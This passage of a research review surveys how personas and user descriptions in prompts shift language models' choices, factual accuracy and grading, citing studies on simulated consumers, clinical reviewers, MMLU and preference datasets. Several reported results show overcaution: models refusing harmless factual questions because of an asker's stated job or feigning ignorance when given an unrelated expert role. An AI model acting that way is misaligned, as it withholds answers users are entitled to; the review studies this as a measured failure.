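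A pass rate also doesn't measure how much a persona changes the model's judgment, since the model may already favour the chickpea curry without one. Huang and colleagues checked that a model couldn't pass by guessing or by always taking the first option, but they left runs with no profile, or with another person's profile, to future work.

### When the profile is silent

The vegan's profile contains the answer, but most profiles of real customers don't. A study of design preferences suggests that such profiles can contribute little. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 preference tests that companies and other organisations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. In these tests, people choose between versions of a design, such as two layouts of a page or two wordings of a notice, and often explain why. The tests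 covered 78 choices and 2,073 people.

Kuric and colleagues gave the same images and questions to GPT-4.1. In their main set-up, the prompt described the whole audience's ages, education, personalities and any relevant experience, and the model generated answers for 20 participants at a time. The model's favourite design matched the real favourite in 53% of tasks. Guessing would have matched in roughly 40%, since the simulated participants used an average of 2.6 options per task. The split of votes differed significantly from the real one in 44% of tasks, and the simulated audiences were more evenly divided than the real ones.

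They then asked again without giving any details about the participants. The split of votes differed from the real one in 46% of tasks instead of 44%, and the distance from the real votes hardly changed. GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons before answering, matched the real favourite more often, in 65% of tasks, but its vote splits were not significantly closer to the real ones.

Three features of the design limit what this result shows. Where a test had no particular target group, Kuric and colleagues took the details from general statistics on internet users, so the detailed prompt often described roughly the audience a model would assume anyway. The prompts also described audiences rather than individuals. Finally, the published figures compare each simulation with real people. They show that the two were about equally wrong, which is good but not conclusive evidence that they gave the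 same answers.

Describing people one at a time changed the answers for the worse. With an individual profile in each prompt, the split of votes differed from the real one in 91% of tasks, and the simulated people used only 1.8 of the available designs on average. Despite their different profiles, they mostly picked the same design. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI shopping agents similarly concentrate on a few products. Kuric and colleagues suggest that the audience prompt did better mainly because it led the model to expect variety.

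*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), another study of visual material, asked simulated consumers, each given an age and a gender, to judge marketing images. Neither attribute consistently affected their judgments or their responses to changes in the images across four combinations of GPT model and format. The one exception was a small tendency for older personas to report less excitement in one experiment.

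These results make sense if a profile can only steer choices it has some bearing on. For other choices, the model has to get its answer from somewhere else, and different models give different answers. In one of its industry cases, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* gave the same 1,000 simulated customers to GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna and asked the most they would pay for services such as having a stranger inspect a used car. The descriptions included no prices, and the customers answered on a ten-step scale from $10 to $500. For the same customer and service, the two models chose the same step only 27.0% of the time, but they were within one step 71.6% of the time. An income bracket gives a rough idea of what someone can afford, but the model supplied the exact figure.

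### When the profile implies the answer

Another case in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* seems to point the other way from the design study. It concerns professional priorities instead of tastes, but the question is still which of several reasonable options the person would put first.

The researchers created 800 simulated reviewers, 200 in each of four groups: cancer pharmacists, specialists in molecular genetics or pathology, research coordinators and clinical investigators. All reviewed the same fictional patient's record for a cancer drug trial. An AI assistant had marked the patient as eligible, although a genetic result was still pending and the patient was taking a drug that the rules excluded. The reviewers said what they would prioritise.

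With GPT-5.6-Sol playing the reviewers, 99.5% of the pharmacists put medication compatibility first and all of the molecular specialists put the genetic evidence first. Most coordinators (97%) and investigators (80.5%) prioritised a complete, documented eligibility check. When the researchers removed the profiles but kept the same task, a complete check was the most common choice in all four groups, at 58% to 63%.

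To summarise the change, they used Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two sets of categories are linked. Here the categories are the reviewer's profession and the reviewer's priority. The calculation compares the number of answers in each combination with the number we would expect if profession and priority were unrelated, and adds up the discrepancies into a statistic called chi-squared (χ²). Then

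V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of answers and k is the number of professions or the number of options, whichever is smaller. A V of 0 means that knowing someone's profession tells you nothing about their priority, and a V of 1 means that it tells you the priority exactly.

V was 0.928 with profiles and 0.063 without them. Four groups of 200 people answering at random would produce a V of about 0.06, so the link disappeared.

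Without the profiles, the model could not tell that it was supposed to be a pharmacist, because the four groups were only labels in the researchers' records. The default judgment is a more informative comparison. Most of the model's default answers favoured a complete check, and the pharmacist's profile moved nearly all of them to medication compatibility. For each profession, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash produced the same leading priority, although only 66% of Opus's molecular specialists chose the genetic evidence.

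The researchers note that they assigned the "review dimensions" in the profiles themselves, so each reviewer came with a description of professional responsibilities and of what to look at. These profiles therefore fall somewhere between implying a priority and stating it, and a profile that gave only a job title would better test what the model infers. The researchers also note that they had no answers from real pharmacists or pathologists to compare with, so it is unknown whether real pharmacists are anything like 99.5% unanimous.

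The two studies don't contradict each other, because they removed different kinds of detail. Little changed when Kuric and colleagues removed details that had little to do with the choice, but nearly everything changed when the clinical study removed details written for the choice. We can't conclude from either result what a profile does in general, and an average over both kinds of question would mostly depend on how many of each the researchers included.

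Two further cases from the same industry collection fall in between. In one, simulated young users rated three opening messages for a service that uses music to support wellbeing: one citing science, one in the voice of a warm companion, and one that began by asking how the user felt. On a seven-point trust scale, the companion message scored 0.64 points lower than the scientific one without profiles and 0.09 points lower with them. But the order of the three messages was the same either way, for both trust and intention to start, so the profiles would not have changed which message a company chose.

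In the other, simulated business clients considered a revised contract from their accountants. With profiles, a version that changed both the payment and the liability terms got 17.25 points more acceptances than one that changed only the liability terms. Without profiles, it got 15.5 points fewer, which reversed the recommendation. The researchers warn that the reversal may not come from the profiles alone, because the two prompts were also put together differently. The profiles were also bound to affect the results, because the researchers had made a quarter of the clients hostile and distrustful, and none of those clients accepted the double revision.

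### Do implied tastes resemble real ones?

A reasonable inference from a profile can still be wrong about the person. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 50 people talking to a chatbot that recommends beauty products. The personas who were salon owners and nail professionals rated the chatbot lower than those looking for practical everyday care, because they wanted ingredient details and professional suppliers that the catalogue lacked. Ratings also varied between groups of personas for film and medical chatbots, but less for a financial chatbot, a survey and a shopping site.

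A developer would like to hear a complaint like the salon owner's before launch. But Liu and colleagues checked only whether each conversation fitted the assigned persona, and left a comparison with real users to future work. A real salon owner may already have a supplier and never ask a chatbot about stock.

The best evidence that ordinary demographic facts can bring simulated tastes closer to real ones comes from consumer research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compared simulated consumers' willingness to buy products with ratings from real surveys. A Gemini model given demographic profiles reached 92% of the highest correlation the researchers considered achievable, but only 50% without them. The researchers suggest that without a sufficiently detailed persona, the model rates everything more favourably and makes too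 little use of the product descriptions.

This is a much larger benefit than Kuric and colleagues found, and the studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that these simulated consumers rated written product concepts, where income or age is obviously relevant, while the participants in the design tests compared images. The 92% also describes how well the simulated consumers match a group, not individuals.

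The positive and negative results come from groups with opposite interests. The benchmark, the industry cases and the beauty chatbot study have overlapping research teams that build software for simulating users. All three researchers behind the design study work for UXtweak, whose platform runs tests with real people. This doesn't justify dismissing either side's results, but an independent replication would be useful.

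Researchers can measure people's tastes first, so that the model doesn't have to guess them. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), 52 people divided 100% among three brands of instant ramen according to their preferences, and the researchers put each person's division into the prompt with the rest of the profile. The model then considered a promotion on one of the brands and answered whether the person would buy anything, which brand, and how much. The researchers could check its answers against those of the real respondents, who had answered the same questions. With the person's preferences already in the prompt, the model only had to predict how far the promotion would shift the person's choice away from them.

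## Do personas change judgments of correctness?

Giving a capable model a persona usually moves its average score on factual and reasoning questions by a few points at most, more often down than up. This supports the common claim better than the evidence on style or taste does, but personas do not leave correctness untouched. Some personas greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly, personas affect older and smaller models much more, and many individual answers can change while the average stays steady. Most of the evidence also concerns models that answer questions, and hardly any concerns models that judge other people's answers, although the claim is about judgments.

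### Where the person stands in the prompt

Take a quiz question: which European country calls its parliament the Vouli? (The answer is Greece.) There are three ways to bring a retired nurse into the prompt, and researchers often discuss them as if they were one:

- Answering as a persona: the prompt tells the model that it is a retired nurse and asks it the question.
- Answering a described user: the nurse asks the question and mentions who she is.
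- Judging as a persona: the model sees two answers, Greece and Bulgaria, and picks the one that the nurse would call right.

When a prompt describes the user, the model should give her the same facts as anyone else, though it may reasonably change the wording. When the prompt instead gives the model a persona, the desired answer depends on the purpose. A developer who writes "you are a historian" hopes for better answers, while a researcher simulating a nurse wants the answers she would give, including her mistakes. The same ambiguity arises when a model judges answers as a persona, and it matters more there because developers may use the verdicts to train or rank other models.

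Researchers have run many large experiments on how language models answer questions as a persona, and a few on how they answer a user described in the prompt. They have barely tested whether a persona changes which of two answers a model judges correct.

### Answering as a persona

The best control comes from an early experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024). In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, they put a sentence of the form "You are a …" before questions to seven models, ranging from a very small Gemma model to GPT-4. They used 162 personas from twelve categories, including occupations, religions, social classes and political figures. Three of their five datasets had right answers, and the other two concerned attitudes and toxic language. They also ran 30 control personas, "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. Since all 30 mean the same thing,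 the spread among them shows how much of the spread among the 162 could come from wording alone.

Scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the controls for every model and dataset, including the factual datasets. The controls mostly scored close to the model with no persona. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an asexual person than as a person with a fascist ideology. Averaged over the three factual datasets, the gap between the best and worst persona was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 points for GPT-4, the smallest gap of the seven models.

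These gaps are larger than the effect of a typical persona. The highest and lowest of 162 scores will lie further apart than the highest and lowest of 30, even if both sets are equally variable. On TruthfulQA, a model can also fail a question by role-playing and stating a false belief that it associates with the persona.

Some of the persona rankings held across models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, personas with graduate education scored higher than those with college education, who scored higher than those with only high school. That is roughly what a simulation of schooling should produce. But "man" and "woman" also outscored "nonbinary person" and "transgender person", although a person's gender doesn't justify a lower score on academic questions.

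A persona can change how willing a model is to commit to an answer, as results on the BBQ dataset show. BBQ asks questions about people in short scenarios. Half of the scenarios give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". GPT-3.5's personas differed by up to 45.67 points in how often they chose "unknown", and GPT-4's by up to 9.19 points. A cautious persona does well on the ambiguous scenarios and badly on the clear ones, and these effects can partly cancel in an overall score.

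Expert personas helped only on a narrow range of questions. Among the 193 prompts (the personas, the controls and no persona), the psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, 20th on social science and 56th on the whole of MMLU. The model with no persona ranked third, fourth and first on the same three sets.

A harder test a year later found even less benefit. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton business school, tested six models on 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of twelve prompts, whose personas included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the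 plain prompt for any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from an expert persona, and there were nine significant losses.

The exceptions are probably quirks, since dozens of comparisons will produce a few gains by chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to about 9 points on MMLU-Pro from expert personas, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on GPQA with the young child persona, which a child's knowledge can't explain.

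The personas with little knowledge often lowered scores. The layperson, child and toddler personas all lowered o4-mini's scores on GPQA. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field also backfired. It refused an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. All six models are now old, so these results may not carry over to current ones.

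Demographic labels seem to have less effect than roles. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had models answer 1,800 MMLU questions as a man or a woman, as a member of one of four ethnic groups, or as an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. Across 720 comparisons between pairs of personas, they found 5 significant differences, or 2 after correcting for the number of tests, few enough that chance alone could easily explain them.

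However, each comparison covered only 100 questions and used McNemar's test, which checks whether the questions that only one persona gets right are split evenly between the two. If two personas differ on ten questions and one gets eight of them right, the result is not significant. If they differ on forty and each gets twenty right, the test finds no difference. The 715 null results are therefore good evidence that no group scores much worse than another, but weak evidence that the answers stayed the same.

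### Better manners, worse recall

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026) suggests that studies disagree on whether personas help because the effect depends on the task. Hu, Rostami and Thomason gave six models personas such as a maths expert or a safety monitor, each written at three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a language model scores out of 10, long expert personas raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and information extraction (by 0.65 points for extraction), but lowered them for coding (also by 0.65), humanities and maths. On one benchmark, a safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate for attempts to bypass safety rules from 53.2% to 70.9%.

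One maths problem was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the probability is 35/36. With the maths persona, it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. It learns facts and basic reasoning in pre-training, and tone, format and refusal in post-training. They suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions, which strengthens what it learned in post-training and interferes with recall. In support of this, they found that models tuned more heavily to follow system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) lost more accuracy on MMLU with a persona and gained more on safety.

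The drop on MMLU is the firmest of these results because MMLU is scored against an answer key. The split of MT-Bench tasks into those that personas help and those they hurt is less convincing. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, so a gain or loss in one category rests on about ten questions. Reasoning improved while maths got worse, and Hu and colleagues count the reasoning gain as one of formatting, a classification they could make only after seeing the result. The model that graded the answers may also have scored the more structured replies higher for their structure alone. Models distilled from a reasoning system improved on reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, even an unrelated one, so the longer prompt may have caused those gains.

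Many requests to chatbots have no reference answer to check against. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from logs of real conversations in which users gave a chatbot a role and then a task, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on acute heart failure. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as using no commas or replying in a set format. A fixed model played the user for three to five turns. Comparing the same task with and without a role is a stronger design than comparing roles across different tasks, although the two conversations can diverge after the first turn.

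A model judge with a checklist scored the expert depth of answers from eight recent models. The role raised the score by 7.7 to 19.8 points in six models and by 1.0 in Llama-3.3-70B, and lowered it by 0.2 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The clearest drawback was that compliance with the rules fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30 points.

Ji and colleagues also report that personas led models to add more unsupported specifics, such as citations, statistics and quotations. This effect was much smaller than the others. Their score for non-fabrication fell in six models and rose in two, with changes from −2.45 to +0.91 points. The score measures only the risk of error, because nobody looked up the citations to separate invented studies from real ones that the model recalled without support.

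The judge rated domain claims as more accurate for seven of the eight models, which seems to contradict the fall on MMLU. Multiple-choice questions give an expert persona no room to show useful detail, so part of the difference may be real. But a model judge that checks no outside source may also mistake expert-sounding writing for accuracy, and a cardiologist persona produces that kind of writing.

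### Answering a described user

A factual question, such as where a German biologist studied medicine, has the same answer whoever asks it. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested whether describing the asker changes models' answers. They took five factual question sets, kept only the questions that two automatic classifiers both labeled objective, and put a description of the asker before each one. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee researcher on biological rhythms. Others, such as a shipbroker, came at random from a large collection of personas. A system prompt told the six models to act as objective question-answering assistants, so the results already reflect one obvious remedy for persona effects.

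The effect was largest on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No description | On-topic asker | Off-topic asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
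| Llama 4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

An off-topic asker significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models, and Sonnet 3 lost about 55% of its right answers. An on-topic asker significantly raised the accuracy of three. On the other four datasets, most models' accuracy barely changed. The exception was Sonnet 3, which fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while Sonnet 3.5 fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%.

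Akpinar and colleagues sorted 2,000 cases in which an off-topic description had changed whether the answer was correct into overlapping categories. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered correctly without the description. In 565, it remarked that the question did not fit the person. In 229, it withheld the answer because of what it guessed about the person's intentions. For example, when a user described as a safecracker asked about the Vouli, the Greek parliament, the model refused to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model mistook the description for its own identity, and in one of these it responded to a geography question by saying that it only knew about dentistry.

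So most of these errors are failures to answer. A refusal is marked wrong, but it doesn't mean the model now places the Vouli in another country. The drop in accuracy overstates how much the description changed the model's factual judgments, although a user who needed the answer still doesn't get it.

Refusals over an unsuitable profession seem to fade in better models. Descriptions of how someone treats evidence had a larger effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Sonnet 3.5 scored 31.5% with no description of the asker and 31.4% with an off-topic one. Its score fell to 16.0% when the asker was a sceptic who demanded original documents, and to 14.5% when the asker was a credulous reader who accepted anything. The tested models wrote these personas for each question, so the descriptions are closer to the question's subject than a random persona such as a shipbroker. This makes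 the test severe but realistic, since people who distrust official sources do ask chatbots about them.

Real users seldom introduce themselves with a one-line biography, so a model is more likely to learn about them from a name or earlier messages. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compares six cues to a user's identity: a name or an explicit statement of identity, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation, either with a real person or generated by a model. The study covers ten personas, each defined by a single age group, gender or ethnicity, and more than ten million replies from seven models. Two of its tasks involve correctness. In one, the model judged whether medical claims from news articles and blogs were true. In the other, it judged whether a user should see a doctor, and doctors had confirmed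 that the right advice did not depend on the user's demographics.

On one health question, Gemma-3-27B's answer depended on how the prompt conveyed the user's gender. Without any cue, the model answered yes. When the user stated a gender ("I am …"), it answered no for female, non-binary and male users. When the system prompt stated the gender instead, it answered yes only for the non-binary user. When the cue was a name, it answered yes only for a typically male one, and when the cue was an earlier conversation, it answered yes for every user. A researcher would therefore report a bias towards men after testing only names, but no bias after testing only conversations.

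The six cues gave strongly correlated results across all the tasks, so this question is an extreme case. But the differences between groups depended on the cue, and explicit statements of identity produced larger differences than subtler cues did. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a single cue. Much of the research on described users relies on explicit statements, so it probably overstates the differences a typical user would experience.

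A test can also confuse the effect of the user's profile with the effect of what the user claims. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a condition that gives the user's profile and then has the user say "I strongly believe the answer is", followed by a wrong option. If the model agrees, it may be deferring to the stated belief, and might have done so without the profile. Separating the two effects requires a comparison that keeps the claim and removes the profile.

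### Judging whether an answer is right

Sorokovikova and colleagues also ran an experiment that falls between answering a described user and judging. The user said "I am a female" or "I am a male", gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct, and the model had to reply yes or no. These verdicts showed a consistent bias, unlike the scores on the exam itself. Wherever the difference between the sexes was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, whether the answer was right or wrong.

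Being more lenient towards women lowers the standard that an answer has to meet, but average accuracy may not change at all. Suppose a judge sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It accepts 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so 170 of its 200 verdicts (85%) are correct. With a persona that makes it more lenient, it accepts 95 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. It is still correct 170 times, but ten verdicts have changed, and five more people are told that a wrong answer is right.

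*SLMJury*, a study of small models as graders, comes closest to testing how models judge when given a persona. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava had five small models mark answers to maths, science and common-sense questions under six role prompts (Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpfulness), with 64,824 verdicts per prompt. When the judges replied with a single word, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% across the six roles, and Phi-4's varied by 0.55 points.

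Personas affected weaker judges more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it played the lenient grader. Leniency can only cause errors on wrong answers, so a drop of 10.2 points across all verdicts means that it accepted a much larger share of the wrong ones. Some judges were also easier to sway when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about one point across roles when it answered at once, but by 11.7 points when it reasoned first, mainly because the strict grader rejected correct answers. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives the persona more opportunities to influence the verdict.

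These results support the claim that strong judges hold their verdicts on correctness, but the task was easy. Each judge had the reference answer and only had to compare another answer with it. The roles described grading styles rather than people such as nurses or students, and the judge never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Even Qwen3-14B's range of 0.08 points, about 52 of 64,824 verdicts, is a net figure, so many more verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

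Judging how relevant a document is to a search query is a related task. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) found that most models gave similar judgments with and without a persona. Llama-3.1-8B was again unstable, and personas did not consistently bring judges closer to human ratings. Unlike arithmetic, relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and on such tasks researchers may want a persona to change the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), for example, examines whether a demographic profile moves a judge closer to the spread of labels that the real group gives to a text.

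These studies show that instructions about how to grade have little effect on competent judges that have the correct answer. They don't show whether a model without the answer, told to choose as a 60-year-old farmer would, picks the wrong solution more often than it does by default. The second case matters more, because developers compare assistants this way when they use simulated users, but there is less evidence about it.

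### A steady score can hide changed answers

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) measured how many answers can change while the average score stays the same when a model answers as a persona. They gave five open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas. They tested each persona in 48 settings, which combined four ways of introducing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures.

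They compared the settings in two ways. One was the average difference in accuracy between two settings. The other looked at individual questions. For each persona, they counted the questions that it got right in all 48 settings and the questions that it got right in at least one, and calculated

instability = 1 − (right in all settings) / (right in at least one setting)

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by an average of only 0.97 points between two settings. Yet its instability was 57.7%, meaning more than half of the questions a persona ever got right were answered wrong in at least one other setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy difference was 3.0 points and the instability was 78.3%.

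A question counts as unstable if the model slips even once in 48 attempts, so the instability figure rises with the number of settings. A question that a model misses only 1% of the time, independently in each setting, would have a 38% chance of at least one miss. So the 57.7% doesn't mean that switching from one prompt to another changes half the answers.

Even if a persona got every question right at least once, at most 42.3% of all the questions could be right in every setting. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy is 67.8%, so at least 25 percentage points must come from questions that the same persona gets wrong in some other setting. More than a third of the right answers in a typical run therefore depend on the wording or on luck.

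This instability appears even when the persona stays the same, so it serves as a noise floor for persona effects. It also weakens claims about particular personas. Guerra-Solano and Li found that the best and worst personas differed between a stable setting and an unstable one, and that changes to how the question was asked mattered more than temperature. A finding that one occupation outscores another may therefore reflect the prompt more than the occupation. The orderings that Luz de Araujo and Roth found in several models, such as the one by education, are less likely to be accidents of this kind, but their study used only one form of persona sentence.

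Basil and colleagues also report that in the Wharton test, a persona could greatly improve or worsen performance on a single question, though its overall effect was small. They ran 25 trials per question, so they could detect these changes more reliably than a study that asks each question once.

If a persona changes a model's answer to a factual question, at least one of the two answers is wrong, whereas a changed answer to a question of taste may mean that the model correctly understood a different person. Average accuracy can stay the same even if the persona introduces mistakes, as long as it corrects about as many, so a patient could still get a wrong answer to a question that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. To show that a persona leaves correctness unchanged, a study would have to count the changes in each direction and compare both counts with the noise floor.

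Changing a right answer to a wrong one could still be useful in a simulation if the person described would really make that mistake. A simulated high-school graduate should miss some questions, and the ordering by education suggests that models roughly imitate ignorance. But Luz de Araujo and Roth, and Basil and colleagues, scored their personas against an answer key. To learn whether the simulated graduate misses the same questions as real graduates, researchers would have to ask real graduates those questions.

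## Do personas change which assistant reply is judged better overall?

Ordinary demographic facts in a profile seem to change a model's judgments of whole replies only a little. On conversations from PRISM, GPT-4 matched real people's choices 68.5% of the time with no profile and 72.8% with nine facts about the person, and a single fact did as well as nine. The effects are much larger in data where researchers had a reply rewritten to suit the profile and assumed that the person described would prefer it. Simulated users can predict which of several assistants people like best on average, but they are poor at predicting any one person's favourite.

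An overall judgment is harder to interpret than a judgment of tone or correctness because it combines both with other considerations. One person votes for a reply because it is short, another because it is correct, and a third because it declines a request she finds improper, but all three votes look the same in the data.

### Why people split over the same two replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgments used to train assistants. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, and the researchers treated a difference in scores as a preference. Developers usually reduce such judgments to a majority vote, but the researchers kept the individual votes and found that raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% of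 MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. The table gives the share of disagreements that involved each main cause other than refusals. One disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
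| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including when both replies refused but in different ways. The percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately with each other in their coding (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

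Only some of this disagreement is worth simulating. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. For example, the difference between a rater who always wants short answers and one who wants long ones is systematic. But no profile could predict when a rater will overlook a mistake that they might catch the next day.

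Most of the causes in the table are matters of style, and a persona can strongly shift judgments of style when the profile says which style the person prefers. But a typical profile gives a person's age, country and job, and it isn't obvious that any of these predicts whether that person would prefer a 53-word reply about necklaces or a 356-word one.

Models given no persona tend to favor one reply clearly even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a reply and which developers use to train assistants. One of them, trained on the averaged or majority scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Language models acting as judges also consistently picked a winner on pairs that divided raters. A faithful persona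 would have the most room to change judgments on these pairs.

### A testbed with the disagreement built in

PRISM seems well suited to finding such changes because its participants wrote their own opening messages, rated up to four replies from different models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and supplied a detailed profile. Two later projects used it to build simulated judges, but the design of one guarantees a persona effect, so only the other could show that there is none.

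The first is *PERSONA*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), a testbed for methods that adapt an assistant to different users. It contains 1,586 fictional Americans, which the researchers built from census survey records, personality scores and details written by GPT-4. The preference data came from a chain of steps:

1. They discarded PRISM prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words, and had GPT-4 discard those it considered uncontroversial. This left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts.
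2. GPT-4 answered a prompt without seeing any profile.
3. GPT-4 then criticised its answer from the standpoint of one of the fictional people and rewrote it to suit that person, without mentioning the profile.
4. The researchers recorded the rewrite as the reply that this person prefers.

With 200 pairs for each person, this produced 317,200 preferences. As a check, GPT-4 played each person and chose between the original and the rewrite. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

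One published profile describes a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who gardens and votes Democrat. Another describes a ten-year-old girl who would rather draw than talk. If the same question goes to both, the data will contain a grandmotherly rewrite that the first prefers and a child's rewrite that the second prefers. Step 4 excludes any question on which both are happy with the original answer. The disagreement between the two is therefore assumed in constructing the data, so the data can't be evidence for it.

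The filter has a similar effect. GPT-4 removed the prompts on which it predicted people would agree, so the remaining prompts can't be used to estimate how often a persona matters for the questions users actually ask. Still, divisive questions may well bring out the differences between people that a testbed needs.

GPT-4 wrote the original reply, rewrote it and judged between the two versions, so the 96% figure is not independent confirmation. The rewrites were also meant to be shorter. The critique instructions include the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers" for every fictional person, and the rewrite instructions require fewer words than the original. A judge could therefore choose the rewrite because it was shorter or because it was more personal.

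Two comparisons would separate these explanations. The first would have GPT-4 choose between the same two replies with no profile, to show how often the rewrite wins by default. The second would offer each person a rewrite meant for somebody else. Wen and colleagues made the second comparison with explanations of fact-checks, and their simulated reader preferred the version written for it in both orders only 55.9% of the time. The material was different, but the result suggests that the fit between reply and reader would, on its own, produce a rate far below 96%.

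Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people, each to take on one of 20 profiles and answer ten questions. GPT-4's answers agreed well with theirs (kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8). But these participants were choosing on behalf of a persona, like the graduate students who imagined a beginner, so their answers don't show what a real retired manager would prefer.

The testbed is still useful for comparing two methods of personalisation, because that comparison needs preferences that are known in advance and stay fixed, and invented ones will do. But it would be a mistake to cite the 96% as a finding about how much personas change judgments of quality.

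### Asking the same people again

The second project went back to the participants. Two years after the original study, *PRISM-X* had 530 of them talk to four assistants side by side, without knowing which was which. All were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1:

- the standard assistant, as Meta released it
- the pooled assistant, trained further on the PRISM ratings of all participants together
- the individual assistant, trained on the same ratings but with a separate learned code for each participant
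- the prompted assistant, a standard model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

People ranked the assistants after each of up to four conversations. The individual assistant was 1.7 times as likely as the standard one to come first, the pooled assistant 1.6 times as likely, and the prompted assistant 0.8 times as likely. Describing the user in the assistant's prompt therefore made its replies less popular, mostly because it made them shorter. Individual training added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale to pooled training, and much of what these people liked was shared.

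The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their own description of their values, and a few sentences from 2023 in which they had said how an AI should behave. These profiles are richer than those in most studies, and 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected what they wanted.

In one version, the simulated user read the four conversations that the real person had held and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the assistants. The table compares both sets of rankings with the real person's over 1,855 trials.

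| Source of the ranking | Rank agreement with the person | Named the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

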